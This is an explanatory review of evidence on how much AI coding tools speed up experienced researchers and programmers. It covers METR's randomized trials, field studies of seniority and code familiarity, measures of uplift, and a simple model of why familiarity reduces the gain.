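# Does AI speed up senior researchers at frontier AI labs a little or a lot? What studies of expertise predict

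## What is being predicted, and what is the expertise gradient?

Uplift is how many times more a person or group gets done with AI than without it. An uplift of 1x means that AI changes nothing, and 2x means that output doubles. The expertise gradient is how uplift changes as a person's skill at the work or familiarity with it rises. Studies of AI at work tend to find more uplift among less experienced people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found an extreme case, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools on code they knew well.

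Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their staff use the coding agents the labs sell, which are AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps with little human input. The labs also hope to automate AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper that proposes ways to track such automation.

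"Senior researcher" here means someone at these companies who has worked in machine learning for years and decides what to investigate, designs the experiments and interprets the results. Many of them still write code. The term excludes managers who no longer do research and engineers who build to other people's plans, however senior. The job requires research judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, which results to trust and when to stop.

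A senior researcher is an expert by any ordinary standard, so the gradient suggests a small gain from AI. But research is largely doing things nobody has done before. A senior researcher may spend the morning in training code that another team wrote last month and the afternoon on a statistical method they last used in graduate school. For that work, the gradient suggests a large gain. Becker and colleagues' trial is compatible with both predictions, since they describe the slowdown they found as consistent with substantial speedups in unfamiliar codebases or small new projects.

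How much AI speeds up senior researchers at frontier labs affects how fast AI development may accelerate, because these researchers build the next models, which may speed them up again. Direct measurements inside labs are rare. The evaluation organisation METR saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compares people using one AI model with people using another.

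### What "expert" can mean

The word "expertise" covers at least five different things. General skill is how good someone is overall as a programmer or scientist. Field knowledge is command of a subject, such as reinforcement learning or accountancy. Task familiarity is how well someone knows the particular job, and it has two parts: experience with that kind of task and knowledge of the codebase. A person can have either part without the other. Skill with AI tools is separate from all of these.

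Knowledge of a codebase can matter a great deal on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) timed maintainers and outside contractors on five real issues from an internal code repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Five issues is a very small sample, and the maintainers may also have been better programmers. But the contractors programmed for a living, and a gap that large is hard to explain by general skill.

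A randomized trial assigns people or tasks to AI or no AI by chance, so that the difference in results can be attributed to AI. Even a randomized trial can leave the expertise gradient untested. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes a trial at Google that recorded each programmer's proficiency in the programming language, familiarity with the task's domain and experience with AI tools. Its designers expected frequent users of AI tools to gain more from them. They also expected proficiency and domain familiarity to make people faster, but they did not hypothesize that either would change the benefit of AI, which is the possibility that matters for senior lab researchers.

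Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, rates expertise by task, not by job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. A lab researcher can be an expert at one task and a beginner at another on the same day. Someone with ten years in machine learning and good judgment about which experiments will work can be new to the code that runs them, and may be good or bad at directing an agent.

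The direction of the gradient can depend on which kind of expertise a study measures. In Anthropic's data, sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, against 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Experts also got more work out of each instruction. These results don't show that experts gain more from AI, because they don't measure how well each group would have done without it. An expert might succeed twice as often as a novice and still gain less, because the expert could have done most of the work alone.

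A study in *Science* of more than 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 programmers is harder to explain away. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. Experience here means experience as a programmer, which is weak evidence of how well someone knew the particular code. Quite possibly, AI's benefit rises with general skill and falls with task familiarity. If so, very skilled people working on unfamiliar tasks would gain the most, and senior researchers may spend a good part of their week on such tasks.

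### One week, three figures

People who report that AI makes them "three times as productive" can mean different things. Speed uplift is how much longer the tasks a person now does would have taken without AI. Value uplift is how much more valuable the person's total work is because of AI, allowing for changes in which tasks they choose. The two differ because of task substitution, in which people do more of the tasks that AI has sped up, including some that were not worth doing before.

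METR (2026) illustrates the difference with an engineer who writes documents and changes code. Its example covers one day, which is extended here to a 40-hour week. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the week is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so many of either are worth little without the other. With or without AI, the engineer does best by spending 20 hours on each activity. This yields 20 documents in both cases, but AI raises the number of code changes from 4 to 20.

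Serial labour acceleration is the factor by which all of a company's staff would have to work faster, without AI, for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt, explains that a figure of 4x would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but every technical employee doing four hours' work in each hour, meetings and thinking included. The example gives a company-wide figure if we assume that half of a lab's staff have the week just described, that AI does nothing for the other half, and that the lab's output depends on both halves' work by the same square-root rule.

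| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed uplift | The new week's work would have taken 20 + (20 × 5) = 120 hours without AI, and it takes 40 | 3x |
| Value uplift | √(20 × 20) = 20 with AI, against √(20 × 4) ≈ 8.9 without | 2.2x |
| Serial labour acceleration | √(2.24 × 1), since half the staff gain 2.24x and half gain nothing | 1.5x |

All three figures are correct and describe the same week. The third depends heavily on how much AI helps everyone else, and it could exceed the researcher's own value uplift in a lab where colleagues gained more.

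A fourth measure is how much faster someone with AI would do the old week's work. The 20 documents and 4 code changes took 40 hours and would now take 24, an uplift of 1.7x. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, value uplift lies between this old-task figure and speed uplift. It is at least the old-task figure because someone with AI could always do the old mix of work faster, and would change the mix only if the new one were worth more. It is at most the speed uplift because someone without AI could have produced the same value as the new mix in less time by choosing a different one.

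The proof in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) assumes that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles the total value, and that people divide their time to get the most value. But people misjudge where AI helps them, and METR accepts that such errors could reverse the order.

The gap between speed and value can become enormous when AI makes a task almost effortless. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it so easy. One of the two writers of *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps once a coding agent could produce a working one in a single attempt. The agent cut months of work to minutes, but he had built almost no such software before, which suggests that he did not value it much. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports similar habits among colleagues, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one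 sanity check.

Even a small amount of task substitution can greatly increase speed uplift. In an example from METR's write-up of its survey of 349 technical workers, someone spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI does nothing for the other nine-tenths, that person's speed uplift is 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9x. The survey's respondents, in early 2026, put their speed uplift at a median of 3x and their value uplift at 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording of the question. These are self-reports, and METR suspects that the highest answers are too high. Reported speed uplift is higher than value uplift, as task substitution would produce, although METR had expected a wider gap.

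Randomized trials only partly avoid the problem. In a later trial, some programmers told METR (2026) that with coding agents they took on different types of tasks, which were better suited to AI. The measured time savings may then misstate the gain in value.

These figures don't measure the speed of AI progress, which also depends on computing power. Greenblatt's rough guess is that the pace of AI research varies with serial labour acceleration to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. If computing power stays fixed, the 1.5x in the example becomes 1.5^0.55, or about 1.25x. Greenblatt finds labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give a range of 1.1x to 1.3x. So a researcher could be right that this week's tasks would have taken three times as long without AI, even if the lab's research is moving only about a quarter faster.

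A productivity figure from a lab is hard to use if the lab doesn't define what it measured. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity uplift from a survey of its staff, Greenblatt objected that the company had not made clear what it meant by that. For individual researchers, value uplift is the best available measure because it comes closest to what a person contributes to the lab's progress, but it is also the hardest to observe. Most evidence measures something else and needs to be converted into value uplift.

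### The two predictions

The small-gain prediction is that senior researchers get a modest value uplift, below about 1.5x, and gain less than junior colleagues who use the same tools. It assumes that senior researchers are experts at their daily work.

According to the large-gain prediction, senior researchers are newcomers to much of their work. Their value uplift should be 2x or more, and they should gain about as much as junior researchers, or more if general skill helps in directing an agent. The cut-offs are conventions, and an uplift between 1.5x and 2x would not show which prediction is right.

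Under both predictions, AI speeds up researchers less on familiar work. The predictions differ on how much of the week researchers spend on familiar and unfamiliar work, so evidence about that split could help decide between them. Evidence that a researcher gains less on a project they have worked on for years than in a stranger's code would not, because both predictions imply it.

The size of the uplift alone cannot settle the question either, because AI tools have improved enormously since the early 2025 trial. Better tools could raise everyone's uplift above 2x and leave the gradient as steep as before. Senior researchers would then gain a lot, which fits the second prediction, but still less than junior researchers, which fits the first. Separating the effect of familiarity from the effect of better AI requires comparing senior with junior staff, or one person's familiar tasks with their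 unfamiliar ones, at the same time and with the same tools.

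## How strong is the evidence that experts gain less on familiar work?

Studies that compare tasks suggest that AI helps people less on work they know well than on work they don't. Studies that compare people, such as junior and senior programmers using the same AI tools, have contradictory results on whether senior people gain less.

The two comparisons can give very different answers. Suppose AI halves the time anyone needs for an unfamiliar task and saves no time on a familiar one. If, without AI, unfamiliar tasks take up 80% of junior programmers' time and 20% of senior programmers' time, then AI saves juniors 40% of their time and seniors 10%. A study comparing the two groups would show that seniors gain much less. But a senior programmer who moved to a job with 80% unfamiliar tasks would also save 40%.

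Predicting how much AI speeds up senior lab researchers requires comparing gains on more and less familiar tasks, ideally done by the same person, because a researcher's familiarity with the work varies from task to task. Most studies compare people instead, which mixes familiarity with other differences, including skill with AI tools and the kinds of work that managers give to junior and senior staff. These studies are still useful for checking the small-gain prediction that senior researchers gain less than their junior colleagues. The closest evidence on tasks comes from METR's early-2025 trial, which found a slowdown.

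### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to its code. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new work. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

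Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and could use AI on 136 of them. On those, they could use any AI tool or none, and they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported how long they worked on each task, including any fixes that reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

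Because the programmers described most tasks before the coin flip, AI had little influence on which tasks they did. Trials that count lines of code or completed changes lack this advantage, since their counts can rise simply because AI writes wordier code or programmers split their work into smaller pieces.

Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), an uplift of 0.84x. The interval comes close to zero and 16 people is a small sample, but the result held up in many checks, including other ways of estimating the effect. When Becker and colleagues timed the work from screen recordings, they found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the programmers' own reports on the same tasks. They estimate that three-quarters of the programmers were slower with AI.

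The programmers believed the opposite. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%. So programmers can sincerely report a saving when there was none. In its report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) says it knows of no other study that compares beliefs with measured effects for the same people and the same outcome. The gap between belief and measurement might be smaller with today's agents, which can do hours of work alone.

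The programmers were better at judging where AI would help than how much. The slowdown shrank steadily as the time they expected AI to save rose, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a saving of at least a third. So people's impressions may be more useful for comparing tasks than for estimating the size of the gain.

The slowdown alone doesn't show that expertise reduces the benefit of AI. All 16 programmers were experts on their own projects, so the trial had no newcomers to compare them with. Other experiments had found large time savings among people who knew the code less well, but those experiments also used different tasks and tools. Testing whether the benefit shrinks as expertise grows requires a comparison within the trial.

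### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Before the coin flip, the programmers rated how familiar each task was on two scales. The first rated their experience with that type of task, from 1 if they had never done it, to 3 if they had attempted it once, to 5 if they were expert. Becker and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as high exposure. The second scale rated the need for reference material, from 1 for a task that needed extensive documentation to 3 for one the programmer could do entirely from memory.

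AI slowed the programmers more on tasks they had a lot of prior exposure to, and on tasks that required little reference material. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. They collected ratings of prior exposure and reference needs only for the later half of the tasks, and they warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

By a rough calculation, with only half the data, AI's effect would have to differ greatly between familiar and unfamiliar tasks for the difference to be detectable. If the later tasks were as variable as the rest and split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar, each group would contain about 60 tasks, some done with AI and some without. Judging by the width of the main confidence interval, AI's effect on task time would have to differ between the groups by a factor of about 1.55 to reach statistical significance. If familiar tasks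 took 50% longer with AI and unfamiliar ones took the same time, the difference would fall just short of significance.

Tasks were also not randomly assigned to be familiar or unfamiliar, so familiar tasks may have differed in other ways, such as being in the most specialised parts of the code. And the analysis pools all the programmers' tasks, so it does not strictly compare each person with themselves. Part of the difference could come from programmers who rated most of their work as familiar and gained less from AI for some other reason.

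The paper is also inconsistent about the scores for reference material. One sentence describes scores of 2 or less as low need, but on the questionnaire a low score meant needing more material. This is probably a slip in the wording, but if the analysis used the same labels, the result would be reversed, with a larger slowdown on tasks that needed more looking up. The result for prior exposure doesn't depend on those labels.

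The trial may also understate the effect of familiarity, because every programmer worked on a project they already knew. A programmer might give a task the lowest familiarity score because they had never written that kind of test, even though they had known the project for years. The contrast between familiar and entirely unfamiliar work could therefore be larger than the one Becker and colleagues measured.

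The programmers' comments fit the ratings. One was using Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points when a programmer saves or shares changes, for the first time and thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another thought an AI agent could not beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. These are impressions of time saved, which were unreliable in the same trial, but they concern where AI helps, and the programmers' forecasts about that were informative.

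Inexperience with AI could also explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed them about as much as it slowed the others. One programmer with more than 50 hours of practice in Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared, a second programmer told METR that they had practised for more than 100 hours before the trial. Including that person's tasks brings the estimated gain among practised users to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the question, but their results give little support to the idea that practice alone would have removed the slowdown.

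### The late-2025 follow-up

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. A negative figure in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

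| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI (95% interval) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x |

The estimate for returning programmers suggests that better tools can turn a loss into a gain on familiar work. But the intervals around both late-2025 estimates include the possibility of no change.

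In the central estimates, the new programmers gained less from AI than the other group, which is the opposite of what one might expect if AI helps less in large, mature projects that people have known for years. The difference between the two groups is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The comparison is also a weak test of whether AI helps less on familiar work, because both groups worked on their own existing projects.

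METR believes that its late-2025 figures probably understate how much AI helped, because the programmers and tasks with the most to gain were the most likely to be missing (METR, 2026). By then, more programmers were unwilling to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people too. Of the programmers who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

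Holding back a few tasks from a study can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the other six. With AI, the ten tasks take eight hours, a saving of 20%. If the programmer submits all six of the tasks that AI doesn't speed up but only one of the four that it does, the seven tasks take 6.5 hours instead of seven, and the measured saving falls to 7%.

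METR also noticed problems it considers less severe. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

The missing tasks make the gradient especially hard to measure. If programmers mostly held back unfamiliar tasks because they expected AI to help most with them, the tasks they submitted were mostly familiar. The follow-up would then provide little evidence of how much the same people gain on unfamiliar work.

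The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's released data to examine whether time savings from AI differed between tasks and between programmers. TFD estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall, 12% on tasks where programmers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The programmer with the largest estimated gain saved 25%. TFD gives no confidence intervals for these figures. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because a high threshold gave a larger difference, and that threshold picks out long tasks as well as tasks that suit AI.

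TFD gauged the effect of selection by assuming that half the tasks and programmers were missing and would have gained about as much as the biggest gainers in the data. This deliberately generous assumption gives an overall time saving of 20%, or an uplift of 1.25x. Even that may be too low, because the estimate uses only tasks that programmers were willing to submit and so cannot reflect the 20-hour jobs they kept back.

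All these figures are now out of date. In a pilot that METR published in November 2026, participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up from the change of model alone. Opus 4.6 was already newer than the tools of 2025. The early-2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how much experts gain today, though they may still gain less on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones.

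### Junior and senior programmers

In early studies of AI assistants, less experienced people gained most. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a web server as quickly as possible. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, finished 55.8% faster. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the less experienced participants gained more. It also summarises a trial by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Productivity rose by 26% on average, mainly among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a similar pattern among customer-support workers. Becker and colleagues chose to study highly skilled programmers partly because there was less research on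 them.

The two programming trials are now mainly of historical interest because both tested AI weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Peng and colleagues' task also suited AI unusually well, since the model's training data probably included many similar web servers. Cui and colleagues counted output, which can rise even when programmers do no more useful work.

More recent studies often find that senior people gain as much as junior people, or more. In the *Science* study of about 160,000 programmers, the gains went to experienced ones. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), an earlier version of that research, follows the same developers as their use of AI changes, which removes fixed differences between heavy and light users. But the average effect was small. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the functions that US developers contributed, and the researchers conservatively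 estimate that it raised the volume of those contributions by 2.4%, though volume is a poor measure of time saved.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The researchers compared each developer's monthly number of pull requests (proposed code changes) before and after they started using AI. Colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months served as a control for company-wide trends.

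| Level | People | Change in monthly pull requests with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers below senior level | 163 | +27% |
| Senior engineers | 110 | +42% |
| Staff engineers | 55 | +39% |
| Principal engineers | 16 | +38% |
| Managers | 42 | +86% |

The differences between the four levels of engineer are not statistically significant. He and colleagues had only 16 engineers at the most senior level, principal, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference there. Still, they found no sign that AI helps senior engineers less. Many of the managers had written little code before, so they may combine long experience with little recent practice. AI should help such people most if its benefit rises with general skill and falls with familiarity. But people who wrote very little code before can show large percentage increases without contributing much.

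The effect sizes in the table are uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI, and stricter methods cut the estimated average gain across all developers from 42% to between 14% and 22%. Pull requests also range from trivial to large, although the typical one at this company grew over the period.

Other recent evidence on seniority concerns attitudes and adoption rather than time saved. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers Microsoft's introduction of coding agents early that year. Engineers one level above the middle had about 22% higher odds of trying GitHub's agent than mid-level engineers, while the two most junior levels had 13% and 14% lower odds. One developer thought agents suited senior people, who can break work into pieces that AI can do and check the results. But senior engineers who tried the agent were not clearly more likely to keep using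 it.

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) suggests that AI may help experienced programmers less. In this survey, 48 programmers rated 26 aspects of their work with and without AI. Compared with less experienced programmers, those with at least five years' experience of programming without AI rated work with AI 0.54 points less favourably relative to work without it, and the pattern held for 23 of the 26 aspects. But this could also mean that experienced programmers like ordinary programming more, since they gave higher ratings to work without AI.

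Skill with AI tools complicates all these comparisons. In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. A study could therefore find that senior staff gain more than junior staff at a company where they have practised more with AI, and less at a company where they have practised less, even if seniority itself makes no difference.

### Old code and new code

He and colleagues also tracked each developer's work in older and newer code separately, which comes closer to comparing tasks. After developers started using AI, pull requests rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories they rose by 12%, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change. The difference between old and new code is statistically significant, while the differences between engineers of different levels are not. At this company, the code people worked on seems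 to have mattered more than their seniority.

The age of code is only a rough stand-in for familiarity. Long-serving developers probably know the old code best, so a smaller gain there would fit the gradient. But AI might help less with old code whoever is working on it. The company's core software dates from 2012, and its newer repositories use more modern technology. Developers may also have moved some effort to newer code because AI was more useful there, which would exaggerate the difference. To isolate familiarity, researchers would have to compare the same developer's gains in two repositories of similar age and technology, one familiar and one unfamiliar.

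## Why does familiarity reduce the gain?

People who know a task well can do it quickly without AI. Their familiarity doesn't speed up instructing an AI and checking its output nearly as much, so AI saves them less time.

A simple model shows how this works. Someone using AI writes instructions, waits for the result and reviews it. If the result is unusable, they also have to do the task themselves. The speedup on that task is then:

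speedup = unaided time ÷ (time to instruct, wait and review + chance of failure × unaided time)

The figures in the table are illustrative. They compare a maintainer, who looks after a codebase and knows it well, with a newcomer doing the same task.

| | Maintainer | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided time | 60 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Time to instruct, wait and review | 40 minutes | 75 minutes |
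| Average time with AI, 50% chance of failure | 40 + 30 = 70 minutes | 75 + 150 = 225 minutes |
| Speedup | 0.86x | 1.33x |
| Average time with AI, 10% chance of failure | 40 + 6 = 46 minutes | 75 + 30 = 105 minutes |
| Speedup | 1.30x | 2.86x |

Without AI, the task takes the maintainer one hour and the newcomer five. With AI, the maintainer spends 40 minutes instructing, waiting and reviewing, and the newcomer spends 75. That is two-thirds of the maintainer's unaided time and a quarter of the newcomer's. AI saves time only if this fraction plus the chance of failure is less than one. With a 50% chance of failure, the maintainer breaks even at 30 minutes and the newcomer at 150, so on average AI slows the maintainer down and saves the newcomer time.

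More reliable AI helps both people, but it widens the gap between their speedups. The newcomer's speedup is 1.6 times the maintainer's when AI fails half the time and 2.2 times when it fails a tenth of the time. If AI never failed, the newcomer's speedup would be 4x and the maintainer's 1.5x.

Cutting the overhead has the opposite effect. With a 10% chance of failure, halving the overhead raises the speedups to 2.3x and 4.4x. As the overhead approaches zero, both approach 10x. So the expertise gradient could persist or steepen if AI becomes more reliable without becoming easier to direct and check.

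The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, even though they could choose to work without it on any task. People who could tell in advance when AI would slow them down would not use it then, so having access to it would never make them slower. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five likely causes of the slowdown, since people who believe AI is helping have no reason to stop using it.

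### What it costs not to know a project

The clearest evidence on unaided time comes from a small test in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, though METR has times from both groups for only four tasks. Three AI models from 2024 also attempted each task several times. Maintainers scored the solutions from 0, if they needed fundamental rework, to 1, if the maintainers would accept them into the codebase unchanged.

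| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16x | 1 | 0.88 |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6x | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14x | 1 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19x | 0.75 | 0.02 |

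The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers on every task, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. The extra time looks more like a fixed period of learning the code than a constant multiple of the maintainer's time. If so, unfamiliarity matters most on short tasks, and someone who spends a month in a new codebase does most of that learning only once. But only one of the four tasks took a maintainer more than five minutes, and a larger job would require learning more of the code.

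Maintainers have tacit context, the unwritten knowledge of a project that an AI or a newcomer lacks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example of a maintainer fixing a bug. The maintainer guesses the cause from past bugs, quickly finds the right place in the code, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

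Programmers in the early-2025 trial noticed that AI lacked this knowledge. One compared it to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place. Another had kept a line of code because it handled an odd case in older data, and found that kind of background very hard to give to a model. Becker and colleagues list missing tacit context as one likely cause of the slowdown, but their evidence for it consists of comments like these.

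### Time horizons and low-context humans

In METR's test of four tasks, the models did well on the two that took contractors the least time and failed on the two that took them the most. The maintainers' times predicted the models' success poorly, since three tasks took maintainers five minutes each and the models almost never succeeded on one of those. With so few tasks, the pattern in the contractors' times could be due to chance, but it fits the way METR measures AI ability more generally.

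A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR has people and AI attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve to the AI's results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the probability of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the time people need, h is the AI's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The S-shaped function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so an AI has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon.

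The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the particular task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time. The models' time horizons roughly predicted their results on METR's internal issues when METR measured each task's length by the contractors' times, but not when it used the maintainers' times.

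The contractors and the AI models were slow or unsuccessful for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the codebase, while the models knew them but struggled with the wider context of a real project. AI in 2024 was therefore very useful to someone who didn't know the tools and techniques, and much less useful to a maintainer, who already knew the relevant ones and the project too.

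Time horizons have grown a lot since then. Kwa and colleagues put the best models of early 2025 at around 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate rose from about 5 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

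Experts who know a project would finish tasks that take the contractors 27 hours in less time, but how much less depends on how the contractors' disadvantage grows with task length. If the experts are always 5 to 18 times as fast, they would need only 1.5 to 5.4 hours. If the contractors instead lose a fixed hour or so, the experts would need more than 25 hours. The true figure is probably in between, because a 27-hour project requires learning more about the code than a five-minute fix does.

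The exact horizon also depends on which outsiders METR times. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of growth barely changed.

Horizons appear to be much shorter on companies' own work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The models' lack of context could explain part of that gap, but real work is also messier than benchmark tasks, and the longer horizons in the comparison are extrapolations.

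### Instructing, waiting and reviewing

Maintainers review AI's work faster than newcomers do, but their advantage is much smaller in reviewing than in doing the work themselves. When METR had people score solutions to its internal issues, maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average and contractors took 8, or 2.3 times as long. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to do the tasks. The difference between these ratios produces the gradient in the model, where the newcomer's overhead is 1.9 times the maintainer's on a task that takes the newcomer five times as long.

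Newcomers also review code less reliably. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the correlation between scores was 88–91% for maintainers and 50–60% for contractors. A newcomer may accept a bad change that a maintainer would reject. The newcomer's speedup then looks larger than it is, because someone else has to repair the code later.

In the early-2025 trial, 75% of the programmers said they read every line that AI wrote. But on tasks where they could use AI, they spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting. A task that would take 60 minutes without AI took about 71 minutes with it. Reviewing, cleanup and waiting took roughly 9 of those minutes, which leaves 62 for writing instructions and for ordinary coding, testing and reading.

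This calculation is rough because the time shares come from a subset of tasks with usable screen recordings. But it suggests that AI replaced very little of the ordinary work, and that failed or unfinished output took up more time than reviewing or waiting. The illustrative maintainer has almost the same speedup as the programmers in the trial, but with more overhead and less rework than they seem to have had.

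Waiting matters less if people do other work in the meantime. Many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Suppose 15 minutes of each person's overhead in the model is waiting, and both now use that time for other work. With a 10% chance of failure, the maintainer's speedup rises from 1.30x to 1.94x and the newcomer's from 2.86x to 3.33x. The same saving helps the maintainer proportionally more because their task is shorter. Switching between tasks also takes time, though, and someone supervising five agents still has to review five sets of results.

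### Code that works but isn't ready

In the early-2025 trial, programmers accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions in their code editor. After rejecting one, they sometimes tried new instructions and sometimes gave up. One spent at least an hour using AI before discarding its changes and doing the job by hand. Every programmer reported having to modify the code they accepted, and 56% often had to make major changes.

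People therefore often repair AI's failed work, which takes less time than starting again. A METR study published in August 2025 estimated how long such repairs take. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's codebases, and its code passed the maintainers' automated tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

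The staff estimated that the 15 attempts needed 42 minutes of repair on average, and that the four that had passed needed 26. The original human work had taken about 78 minutes on average. By these estimates, AI would save a maintainer time only if instructing it, waiting for it and reviewing its work took less than 36 minutes in total. The repair times are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the code.

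Tacit context doesn't seem to explain these failures. METR chose projects that discuss their work in public and judged that the agent had all the information it needed. Even the attempts that passed the tests didn't add adequate tests for the new code, and most had poor documentation or formatting. Large, mature projects have high standards for tests, documentation and formatting that don't apply to a script someone will run once and delete. Part of the gradient may therefore reflect the standards of the projects where experts work rather than how well they know the code.

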